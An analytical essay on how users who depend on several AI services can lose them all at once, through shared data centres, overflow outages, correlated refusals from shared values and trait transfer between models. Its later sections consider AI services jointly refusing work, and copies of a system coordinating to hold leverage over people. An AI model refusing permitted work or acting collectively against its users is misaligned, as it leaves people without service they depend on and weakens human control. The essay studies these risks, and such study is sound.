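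Before paying extra for an unrelated service, the hospitals should ask which base model it uses and whether its developer trained it on another system's outputs. They could also run the same set of past scans, with known correct readings, through all the services and compare their mistakes. The comparison should include some clearly unrelated models, because Jo and colleagues found that closely related models can look independent when compared only with each other.

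## Shared computing and the overflow from one provider to the next

Two scan services with unrelated base models can still stop together if they run in the same data centre. They can also stop together without sharing any equipment, if one fails and its customers all move to the other and overload it.

### What unrelated systems share

AI services run on specialised chips in data centres, which draw power from the grid. Many providers rent this computing from cloud companies, and all of them must obey the law where their users live.

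A chip shortage would take the longest to do harm. Most leading developers use chips made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC. If its factories closed tomorrow, the chips already installed would keep working and the hospitals would still get their scans read. But the services would struggle to expand or to replace broken chips, so their spare capacity would shrink as demand grew.

A single power fault can affect many data centres together, whoever owns the AI models inside them. pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) describes a fault on a transmission line in Ashburn, Virginia, in July 2026. Data centres switched to emergency backup power, which removed more than 3 gigawatts of demand, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, from the grid almost at once.

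Cloud companies are another shared layer. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the network-testing firm Ookla points to failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in October 2025 that AI users could quickly notice. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar failure on 23 July 2026. An infrastructure provider's routine maintenance spread to more network devices than intended and cut off traffic to and from one region. After the provider repaired that, its automatic defences against malicious floods of traffic dropped traffic in other regions. OpenAI's services took almost seven hours to recover fully.

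A court or regulator can stop several services at once, even if they share no equipment. If a health ministry banned AI from reading scans, all four services would have to stop on the same day. By contrast, Italy's 2023 order named only ChatGPT, so Italians could still use its rivals.

### Three outages in one morning

On 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, a chatbot from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), all failed on the same morning. Outages at any one of them are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once, as Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026).

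Anthropic reported errors at 6.23 am Pacific Time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, puts the first notice at 6.26. Fifteen minutes later Anthropic said it had found the cause, and at 6.50 it listed seven affected models. Grok failed at about 6.30, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

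ChatGPT kept working for about another hour. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI said a routing error began at around 7.43 and that it made a fix at around 8.17. ChatGPT then had a second period of errors. Engadget reports that OpenAI had resolved the problem by 9.55, while ITPro gives 9.15.

By 8.25 most of the affected Claude models had recovered, and the last errors ended at 9.16. Grok came back at about 10.05.

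Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from 7.43 to 9.16. That figure counts ChatGPT as affected even after the 8.17 fix. Counting only up to the fix gives 34 minutes. Many requests also got through during the outages, since the providers reported raised error rates and not always a complete shutdown.

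Google's Gemini may have stayed largely available. Users reported problems, but Google never confirmed a general failure. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* mentions a limited fault at Google that affected newly created API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the service. A firm could probably have switched to Gemini if it had set up access in advance, but might not have been able to if it signed up that morning. The coding tool Cursor, which offers models from several providers, also had trouble, which its maker blamed on the faults at Grok and Claude.

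### Shared cause, overflow or coincidence

SpaceXAI said that Grok had failed because of an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic could be one of these partners, since ITPro reports that it agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

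Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, so a shared cause is plausible. But Anthropic said only that it had an infrastructure problem, and it also uses computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok must have been running on other machines. A single fault could then have stopped both only by affecting something the two sets of machines shared, such as a power supply or a network.

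Some Claude users got an error code meaning "overloaded", according to an AI-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The code is consistent with a sudden loss of computing capacity, but it is weak evidence about Memphis because the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) describes the same code in a Claude outage on 2 June.

ITPro also reports that users of the social network X speculated that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, because ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two. But OpenAI attributed the failure to the routing error, and IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) records users getting 404 errors, which normally mean that a page can't be found, not that a service is too busy.

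Both explanations could be partly right. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 14 July a routing change sent too much ChatGPT traffic to a small part of its capacity and overloaded it. Extra users would make a fault like that worse. An earlier case gives the overflow conjecture a little more support. When ChatGPT and Claude failed on the same day in June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity failed too, and Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* attributes this to a surge of requests.

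Overflow remains a guess as an explanation for the outages on 3 September. None of the three companies has linked them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud failures that day, and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

Customers therefore can't tell how many independent suppliers they had that morning. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that when providers leave the cause unclear, companies cannot judge how concentrated their dependence is or how likely a repeat is. For example, a hospital using both Claude and Grok would want to know whether a failure at one building in Memphis could stop both.

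### How overflow stops a healthy service

Suppose each of the four scan services handles 25 hospitals and runs at 70% of its capacity. Each then has room for 25 ÷ 0.7 = 35.7 hospitals. If one fails and its hospitals spread evenly across the other three, those three can still serve all 100, but they run at 93% of capacity. If two fail, the remaining two have room for only 71.

| Services lost | Room at the others | Demand as a share of capacity | Hospitals served by AI | Served with human readers added | Loss |
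|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 70% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 107 | 93% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 71 | 140% | 71 | 91 | 9 |
| 3 | 36 | 280% | 36 | 56 | 44 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The loss of 9 assumes that the two overloaded services turn away the extra scans and keep reading the rest. If they accept everything and collapse, the loss rises to 80. So a service that can refuse work during a rush protects even the hospitals it turns away, because they can then send their urgent scans to human readers.

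Losing one service can also be dangerous if its customers don't spread out. Suppose all 25 hospitals choose the same rival, which then has 50 hospitals and room for 36. If it collapses, all 100 hospitals depend on the other two services, which have room for 71 and may collapse as well. Even if the displaced hospitals do spread out, caution can add to the load. If a third of the 25 sent every scan to two services to be safe, the three remaining services would have 108 hospitals' worth of work and room for 107.

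Something similar happened inside OpenAI on 19 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) explains that one copy of a database became unavailable during maintenance by its cloud provider, and the remaining copies in that region could not handle the full load. Requests slowed or failed, which put more load on connected services. Automatic rerouting did not move enough traffic elsewhere, so protective controls began rejecting requests. Engineers then manually redirected traffic to regions with spare capacity, and service was back to normal within about 20 minutes.

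Overflow can make a general stoppage far more likely even without a common cause. If each of the four scan services is independently down on 1% of days, as before, at least two are down on about 0.06% of days, or one day every 4.6 years. If losing any two overloads the other two, the hospitals lose all AI on those days, and by the earlier formula their four suppliers are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones.

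If any single failure brought down the other services, the hospitals would lose all AI on about 4% of days, four times as often as if they had relied on one isolated service.

To survive the loss of any two services, each service would have to run at no more than 50% of capacity. That would take 40% more equipment than they have now, and the extra equipment would earn nothing in ordinary times.

### Counting bad days

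Ookla's study covers the 471 days from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It uses reports from American users of Downdetector, a website where people report problems with a service. Ookla counted a bad day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

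Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. These counts are a poor guide to how often each service was down, because the threshold for a bad day depended on each service's own median. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, which kept its median low, so as it gained users even a moderate number of complaints could count as a bad day. ChatGPT already had many users and needed far more complaints to reach its threshold. It had four of the five days with the most complaints in the study.

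The figures are still useful for judging coincidences. If Claude's 39 bad days and ChatGPT's two fell independently among the quarter's 90 days, the two services would have about 0.9 bad days in common on average (39 × 2 ÷ 90), so trouble at both on the same day would not be surprising. Three services failing within about 80 minutes is harder to attribute to chance, though the calculation doesn't rule it out.

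The number of outage reports also depends on who visits the website. ChatGPT's outage appeared far larger than Claude's on Downdetector, which received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT worldwide on 3 September, but far smaller on Pulsetic. Reports about Claude on Pulsetic peaked at 185 an hour, while the site's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows a peak of 11 an hour for OpenAI.

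### When only one system goes

Other providers usually seem to cope when only one system fails. During one ChatGPT outage, Gemini and Claude had small traffic spikes but mostly stayed stable, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* describes another outage in which people turned to Claude, Gemini and Copilot. These news reports give no traffic figures, but they suggest that chains of collapses like the one in the hospital example are not the norm.

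Switching is harder for a firm that has built a model into its own software. Thoughtworks warns that a replacement model may give different results, so the firm has to keep testing its software with every model it might use. Thoughtworks suggests that the firm might avoid this by switching to another host of the same model. That would help if the first host failed, but not if the developer withdrew the model.

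A government can lose access to a single AI system through a dispute with its provider. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems, after the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI agreed almost immediately to supply the department's classified networks. The order still allowed six months for the changeover, so the department evidently did not expect to switch at once. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court.

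The usual advice to switch to another service is less helpful when several fail together. An undated notice from the University of Iowa said that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini were all having outages and suggested that staff and students use "alternative tools" for critical tasks. The university had not seen any direct effect on its own users, and the services soon recovered.

### What an exit plan covers

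Financial regulators already make firms plan for the loss of a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house, and test the plan.

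Article 29 deals with concentration. Before signing a contract for such a service, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm would have several contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected suppliers. DORA also lets European authorities designate some technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has published a non-binding toolkit, *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management and Oversight* (2023). It covers exit plans at individual firms and helps authorities look for dependencies that could threaten the whole financial system. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Board warned that firms rely on a small number of suppliers and that using similar models and data could make them act alike.

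Suppose the hospitals had to follow rules like DORA's. A hospital that uses service A could comply by naming service B as its alternative and testing the move. This plan would reduce what it loses if A fails, but the hospitals would still lose 80 between them if all four services stopped. A hospital could also comply by moving the work "in-house" to its own AI model, which would keep working through a cloud failure but not a ban. Only a plan that relies on human readers, or on another method without AI, reduces category dependence.

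Ticong recommends testing a backup model by temporarily removing the main one and checking that employees can finish the same task with the backup. This could reveal missing passwords or incompatible software, but it can't replace a drill in which employees work without any AI.

Several exit plans can also rely on the same spare capacity, just as several emergency plans can rely on the same human reader. If all 25 of A's customers name B as their backup, each can pass its own test, although B has room for only ten more hospitals. A regulator could prevent this by having the hospitals reserve places at B, C and D in roughly equal numbers, which would put each of the three at 93% of capacity.

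## What happens when AI systems hold the same values

An exit plan that names a second AI service depends on that service being willing to do the work, and it may refuse even when it is online and has spare capacity. Suppose a ministry asks the hospitals to estimate young asylum seekers' ages from X-rays of their hands, a practice that some doctors object to. All four scan services refuse, although they are running normally.

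An AI system has values, as the term is used here, if its choices follow a stable pattern, such as accepting one kind of request and declining another. This doesn't imply that the system feels anything. Correlated refusal happens when several systems decline the same task for similar reasons without having agreed to.

### Why spare capacity does not help

When a service breaks down, the hospitals can send its work to any other service with spare capacity. They can also send a refused request to another service, but that service may apply the same standard, and adding computers won't help. Engineers can usually repair a breakdown within hours, whereas a refusal lasts until the developer changes the system or the hospital changes the request. The hospitals' monitoring might not detect the refusals, because all four services would still show as available.

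Suppose each service refuses half of the requests to estimate age. If the four decide independently, all four refuse the same request 6.25% of the time (0.5^4). If they share one standard, all four refuse 50% of the time. By the earlier formula, the hospitals have four effective systems in the first case and one in the second. If the services share a standard for half the requests and judge the rest independently, all four refuse about 28% of the time, and the effective number of systems is 1.8.

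The damage also depends on how much of the work is subject to refusal. If age estimates make up 10 of every 100 scans, the shared standard leaves 5 unread by any AI, while independent standards leave 0.6. The human readers can read 20, so they could handle the unread scans in either case, unless they also object to estimating age. The loss reaches 80 scans only if the services refuse everything.

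A high rate of joint refusal alone doesn't show that systems share questionable values. If half the requests were plainly criminal, four unrelated systems with good judgement would all refuse that half. Jo and colleagues faced the same problem when they measured agreement on exam questions.

### Four kinds of similarity

AI systems can resemble one another in several ways, and only some of them matter for withdrawal:

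- **Similar outputs:** the services write their reports in the same phrases.
- **Similar stated preferences:** when someone asks them to choose between two outcomes, they pick the same one.
- **Similar refusals:** they decline the same requests.
- **Similar conduct under pressure:** they act alike when a user insists or when their instructions conflict.

Two services could write almost identical reports and still disagree about whether to make age estimates. Or both could say they would rather not make them, but one could do so anyway when the ministry insisted. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that the gap between models' stated preferences and those revealed by their choices depends on how researchers elicit them. Forecasting whether services would withdraw together requires evidence of what they refuse to do and how they act under pressure, but most of the research measures outputs or stated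 preferences.

### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored every pair of answers for similarity in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. The average score for answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

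For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that answers paired at random scored 0.1 to 0.2, though they say this is not a matched baseline. Two advertisements for phone cases will resemble each other more than an advertisement resembles a poem, whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

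Some excess similarity remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Other answers included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, so the models could produce other ideas but rarely did.

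Unlike the two studies above, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people, using seven models from different developers and 102 people recruited online. One of the three tests asked for creative uses of everyday objects such as a fork. On a scale where 0 means that two sets of answers have the same meaning, the average difference was 0.46 between models and 0.74 between people. The models were also more alike on the other two tests, which asked for chains of associated words and lists of unrelated words.

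Part of the gap came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, the averages were 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people. Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible raised their average on the full answers from 0.46 to 0.58, still below the human figure. Similarly, the prompts in *IDEAFix* (2026) made individual ideas more unusual, but models from different providers kept proposing digital and technological solutions.

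Overlapping training data is one suspected cause. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also suggests similar model designs and final training methods. If developers keep using the same sources and methods, hiring a fourth provider may add few new ideas. But a request for a metaphor has thousands of acceptable answers, while a system asked for an age estimate must either give one or decline. Agreement on river metaphors is therefore very weak evidence that systems will make the same choice about age estimates.

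### Similar stated preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested models' preferences, which are closer to values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer.

The researchers repeated the questions in different wordings and orders, then fitted a score, or utility, to each outcome. Their method treats an outcome's utility as varying around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is then:

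P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should pick x about 92% of the time. Larger standard deviations would bring that probability closer to 50%.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, including models from different families. They suspect that overlapping training data caused this, but they did not test that explanation. The models they compared also had similar views on American policy.

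Some of the convergence could come from larger models answering more consistently. Suppose two models' true preferences correlate at 0.8. If half the variation in each model's measured utilities is random noise, the measured correlation will be only 0.4. If noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the measured correlation will be 0.72, although the true preferences are no closer. Larger models did contradict themselves less in this study, so measured similarity could have risen for this reason alone.

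The researchers asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the answers often departed from the models' rankings. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on a table of stated preferences to predict what a service would do with a real scan.

### Traits that pass from model to model

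Systems can also acquire the same preferences when developers train one on another's outputs. In the experiments that introduced "subliminal learning", Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for one animal and had it produce text that did not mention the animal. A student model trained on this text acquired the same preference. The preference did not transfer when the two models had started training from different random values.

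Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning does not strictly require the teacher and student models to share a starting point. They trained students on number sequences produced by teachers, then measured how much more likely each student was to name its teacher's favourite animal than a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

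| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting values, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can cross between unrelated models, but in these tests they usually crossed weakly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds that the hidden signal carries over less reliably between different models than within one. These results make a common base model more worrying than a common teacher. Most of the models in the table are tiny by current standards, with only 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

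A developer who filters one preference out of the training text could still pass on others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits transferred together, so a teacher model that favoured one colour could also strengthen a student model's preference for similar colours.

The trait can persist in a model that no longer expresses it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) traced a trait through ten generations of models, each trained on the outputs of the one before. The original models expressed it in every answer, their immediate students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. One tenth-generation model stopped expressing it when the researchers removed the model's standing instructions. But when they copied that model's internal changes into an untreated model, the untreated model expressed the trait even without those instructions.

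A hospital could therefore test two related services under one set of instructions, find no shared preference, and later discover one under different instructions. But a fondness for an animal is much simpler than a judgement about whether to estimate a child's age, so these experiments don't show that a whole pattern of refusals would pass from teacher to student.

### A shared taste for AI-written text

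In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues tested another preference that models might share. They gave models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose. The version published in 2025 covered 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and used five models as both writers and judges.

The judging models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time. Laurito and colleagues compared the models with people because the AI-written descriptions might simply be better. They warn that AI systems making economic decisions could discriminate against humans.

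Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested whether models favour their own writing over other models' writing. After allowing for how appealing each model's writing was and how much each judge liked AI writing in general, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text. The 95% interval was −0.8 to 4.6, so the true preference could easily be zero. The test would very probably have detected a preference of 5 points.

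The models seem to like a style of writing they share, and they need not recognise or support one another to produce this experiment's results. *Utility Engineering* has a more direct result about AI favouring AI. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. This is again a stated preference, which GPT-4o may not act on.

A shared preference could still make AI harder to give up, even if no system ever refused anything. Suppose all four scan services use referral letters to decide which patients to see first, and all four rate AI-written letters as more urgent. A doctor who wrote her own letters would put her patients at a disadvantage whichever service the hospital used. This would be another version of the competitive trap, in which each user needs AI partly because everyone else has it.

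### Where models differ

The best evidence against a single set of values is in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had AI models write requests that forced a choice between the two. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will save 50%, with no caveats. They also made versions in which the user pushes for one of the values.

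Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Each answer was then scored from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The researchers called disagreement high when the standard deviation of the scores reached 1.5, as it would if six models scored 6 and the other six scored 3.

Of about 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it across most of the models. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, OpenAI's to efficiency and Google's Gemini to emotional depth. But Google and xAI had only one model each in the test, so their results may not apply to those companies' other models.

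The models also refused different things. Three Claude models declined to write a letter in the voice of a user's dead father, which other models treated as a harmless request. OpenAI's o3 gave flat refusals far more often than the rest. Larger models refused one harmless programming request because it involved a feature called "unsafe", while smaller ones accepted it. In each case, a user refused by one model could have gone to another.

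These figures don't show how often all twelve models refuse the same request. The researchers wrote the requests to be divisive and studied refusals mainly among those that divided the models most. A request that every model refused outright would tend to be left out of that group. Fewer than 80,000 of the 300,000 requests produced no significant disagreement, but the models could have agreed on those by helping as well as by refusing.

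All five OpenAI models declined to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good and refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Switching between OpenAI's models would not have helped a user in either case.

### From shared values to joint withdrawal

The argument that shared values could make AI systems withdraw together needs five premises:

1. Leading AI systems have similar values.
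2. Systems with similar values refuse the same requests.
3. Some of those requests are for work that people depend on AI to do.
4. The refusals begin at about the same time.
5. Nobody can get round them before they cause serious harm.

The evidence that AI systems hold similar values is mixed. Stated preferences are more similar among more capable models, but responses from different providers' models still favor different principles when two good ones conflict. Age estimates involve this kind of conflict, because a service has to weigh the ministry's authority against the child's interests.

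Even systems with the same values may refuse different requests. Two services could agree that an age estimate rates 6 out of 10 for potential harm, while one refuses anything above 5 and the other only refuses above 7. Refusals can also come from software outside the model. Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology requests than Claude 4 Sonnet because Anthropic had added a separate filter to Opus. Systems with different values can also refuse the same request, one because age estimates may harm children and another because the estimates are inaccurate.

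The closest measured parallel to joint refusal is the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 firms used various models and each interviewed only the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If every firm had used the same model, that figure would have been 75%. Different models therefore gave applicants many more chances than a single model would have, but far fewer than independent judges would have. Unlike a scan service, though, every firm in the simulation had to reject most applicants.

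People depend on AI for work that it already does. If AI services have always refused to estimate ages, the hospitals never came to rely on them for it. Shared values can therefore cause a withdrawal of service only if something changes.

A change in the world seems a more plausible cause of joint withdrawal than a slow convergence of values, because it could affect every AI system on the same day. Suppose the government announced that it would use all hospital scans to find people to deport. Services with similar values might all stop reading scans as soon as they learned of it. An update to the systems could also cause them to withdraw, but developers release updates on different dates, and if the first to introduce a new refusal lost customers, the others would have a reason to wait.

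Developers could then try to remove the refusal. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions. The hospitals could also return to an older version of a service, or run an open-weight model and retrain it themselves. Larger models in the study rated outcomes less favourably when they involved reversing the models' preferences, but the researchers say this does not show that present models resist such changes.

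The companies behind the systems can also disagree. OpenAI agreed to supply the US Defense Department soon after Anthropic had refused to allow some uses of Claude there. This shows that a customer could find another supplier even for a request that raised serious moral objections. It doesn't show how the models would have responded, because Anthropic refused as a company.

The argument therefore describes a real possibility, though its weakest part is the timing. In the hospitals' case, the AI systems are much more likely to all refuse a few kinds of scan than to all refuse everything, which would lead to the loss of 80.

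### Shared good values and shared mistakes

One reply is that similar values are a reason for confidence if the values are good. If four services share a standard and refuse 1% of requests, all four will refuse the same 1%, whereas if each independently refuses half of requests, all four will refuse 6.25%. The hospitals would be better off with the shared standard, even though they would in effect have only one system.

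A shared standard also stops people from shopping around for a service that will help them do harm. Suppose some people request fake scan reports to support insurance claims. Each service refuses 90% of these requests but also mistakenly refuses 10% of legitimate ones.

| | Independent standards | Shared standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests that at least one service accepts | 34% | 10% |
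| Legitimate requests that every service refuses | 0.01% | 10% |

If 1 request in 1,000 is fraudulent, a million requests include 1,000 frauds. The shared standard stops about 244 more of them but blocks about 99,800 more legitimate requests, or roughly 400 honest patients for each extra fraud stopped. Few people would accept that tradeoff to prevent insurance fraud, but many might accept it to prevent someone from making a biological weapon. A shared standard is therefore most useful for rare requests that could do enormous harm.

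A common answer to the reply is that nobody can be sure the shared values are good, and if all the systems make the same mistake, none of them can correct it. If one service wrongly refuses to read a scan and three accept it, the hospital gets its reading and learns that the refusal was unusual. If all four refuse, the patient gets no reading, and the agreement among the services may make the refusal look right.

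Zhang and colleagues give some support to this answer. They checked five OpenAI models against the company's published rules. All five broke the rules in 9.7% of requests where models disagreed strongly and in 0.7% where they disagreed little. Disagreement was therefore a useful guide to faults in the rules that models with identical values would not have provided.

But the vaccine refusal shows that comparing AI systems with a written standard can reveal conflicts that comparing them with one another would miss. All five OpenAI models gave the same response, and the researchers still flagged it because OpenAI's rules told the models to present views from across the range of opinion. Many readers will think the models were right and the rules wrong, but the comparison revealed the conflict either way.

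The researchers used three AI models, including one of the five OpenAI models under test, to judge whether answers followed the rules. Any two judges gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time. People would still have to decide what the rules should say and settle the disputed cases. A mistake that AI systems share is harder to notice and affects everyone at once, but people can correct it if they keep a standard of their own.

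### Testing for joint refusal

The hospitals could measure correlated refusal directly by sending the same 200 difficult but lawful requests to all four services. Suppose each service refuses 20 of them, or 10%. If the refusals were independent, only about one in every 50 such tests would include a request that all four refused. If all four refused the same 12 requests, the joint refusal rate would be 6%, and the hospitals would have only 1.2 effective systems for this kind of work.

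Human readers should then look at the 12 requests. If they would also refuse them, the services may simply share good judgement. If they think the patients needed the readings, the hospitals should set aside human readers for those cases and ask the providers to change the systems.

A single round of testing would miss refusals that appear only under pressure. The hospitals would have to repeat the requests with different standing instructions, with a user who insists, and with news that changes what a reading will be used for. They should also repeat the test after each major update and include kinds of scan that all four services currently accept, because the services could later start refusing them.

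## Whether AI systems as a group can hold power

If all four scan services refused the same work, the hospitals would lose far more than any one service could cost them. That makes it tempting to say that AI systems as a group have power over the people who use them. The argument runs:

1. People depend on AI as a category.
2. Whoever controls what people depend on has power over them.
3. So AI as a category has power over people.

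The conclusion doesn't follow, because neither premise shows that AI as a category controls anything. A category cannot make a demand, wait for an answer or call off a withdrawal of service. Hospitals depend on antibiotics, but nobody thinks antibiotics have power over them, although a company with a monopoly on antibiotics might. The argument also needs the premise that AI systems, or the people who control them, can act together.

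### A network and a coalition

Emerson used children's friendships to explain the difference between a network of alternatives and a coalition. Child A plays with B and with C, who don't know each other. If one won't play, A can turn to the other, while B and C have only A, so A comes to dominate both. B and C can weaken A's position by becoming friends, because each then has another playmate. But they form a coalition only if they deal with A "as a single actor". Emerson called the result a collective actor, and his historical example was the organisation of labour.

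The hospitals are in A's position, with four services that each want their business. If the services found other customers, they would need the hospitals less, but the hospitals could still bargain with each service by threatening to switch to another. The hospitals would face a collective actor only if the services bargained as a group, which raised the services' total from 16 to 40 in the earlier calculation.

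Emerson thought that unequal relations were unstable and that the weaker side could restore the balance in four ways. It could want less of what the stronger side offers, find it elsewhere, make the stronger side value the relation more, or form a coalition. If the services did combine, the hospitals would have the same four options. They could order fewer scans, train more readers, offer the services something useful, such as old scans to train on, or bargain as a single buyer.

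### A coalition that has not formed

Political philosophers disagree about whether a group can have power over someone before its members have organised. The dispute grew out of the republican theory of freedom, according to which even a slave with a kind master is unfree.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, uses this idea against the theory. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can interfere with him together, though none can do so alone. In one version, one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse to help. They plainly dominate the slave, who relies on both of them to keep refusing. In the other version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that they still dominate him, because he still has reason to flatter them and only their goodwill holds them back.

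Some group of neighbours could overpower almost anyone by acting together, so on this view nobody is ever free. Simpson's critics acknowledge that Dowding had raised a similar objection in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*.

Republicans rely on citizens to keep the government in check, and citizens are not an organisation, so republicans can't simply answer that an unorganised group has no power. Simpson compares citizens to people on a beach who could form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. None of them could do it alone, but it would be wrong to say that they can't save him just because they haven't formed the chain yet. Under the test he proposes, a group has the power to interfere if it would succeed when all its members tried to do so together and everyone else's intentions stayed the same.

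The four scan services pass this test because together they could stop all AI scan reading. But the hospitals' electricians pass it too, so passing doesn't show that AI has any special kind of power.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, reply that a group has the ability to interfere only if it meets two conditions:

- If every member played their part, the other side would give way.
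- If every member wanted to interfere and cared enough about it, they would all actually play their part.

Ingham and Lovett call a group that meets both conditions a team. A group that fails the second is a "mere multitude", and it can't dominate anyone. In their model, two people can block a third only if both give something up to do so. Even if both badly want to, each may do nothing because he expects the other to do nothing.

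They apply this to firms in a competitive market. If every firm cut its output, the price would rise and some buyers would go without. But no firm will cut output alone, because that would barely affect the price and it doesn't expect the others to follow. Laws against collusion stop the firms from organising a joint cut, though it remains physically possible. The scan services are likewise a mere multitude while each expects the others to take any work it turns away.

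Lovett and Pettit (2019) also reject Simpson's argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, saying it rests on a misunderstanding of republican theory. Whoever is right about freedom, Ingham and Lovett's conditions are the better guide to leverage, because the hospitals have no reason to give in to a threat nobody can organise.

Copies of an AI system might meet the second condition more easily than people do. Ingham and Lovett describe an Indian village where everyone has rejected the caste system and knows that the others have too. A villager who secretly changed his mind would expect no help in attacking someone for breaking a caste rule, so he wouldn't try. But if news changed how one copy of an AI system behaved, that copy could reasonably expect the same news to have changed the others.

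### Domination without a coalition

Some philosophers, including Alex Gourevitch and Nicholas Vrousalis, think that domination can be structural, meaning that it can exist without any coalition. On this view, the worker Marx describes depends on employers as a group because of how society distributes and protects property, even if the employers never speak to one another.

This explains why being free to change jobs doesn't fully answer the worker's complaint. One objection is that domination looks much like ordinary misfortune if nobody decided on the arrangement and nobody can end it. One reply is that people make and enforce the rules. Ingham and Lovett also say that a master's power over a slave depends on courts and officials who uphold his ownership, so even the simplest case involves more than two people.

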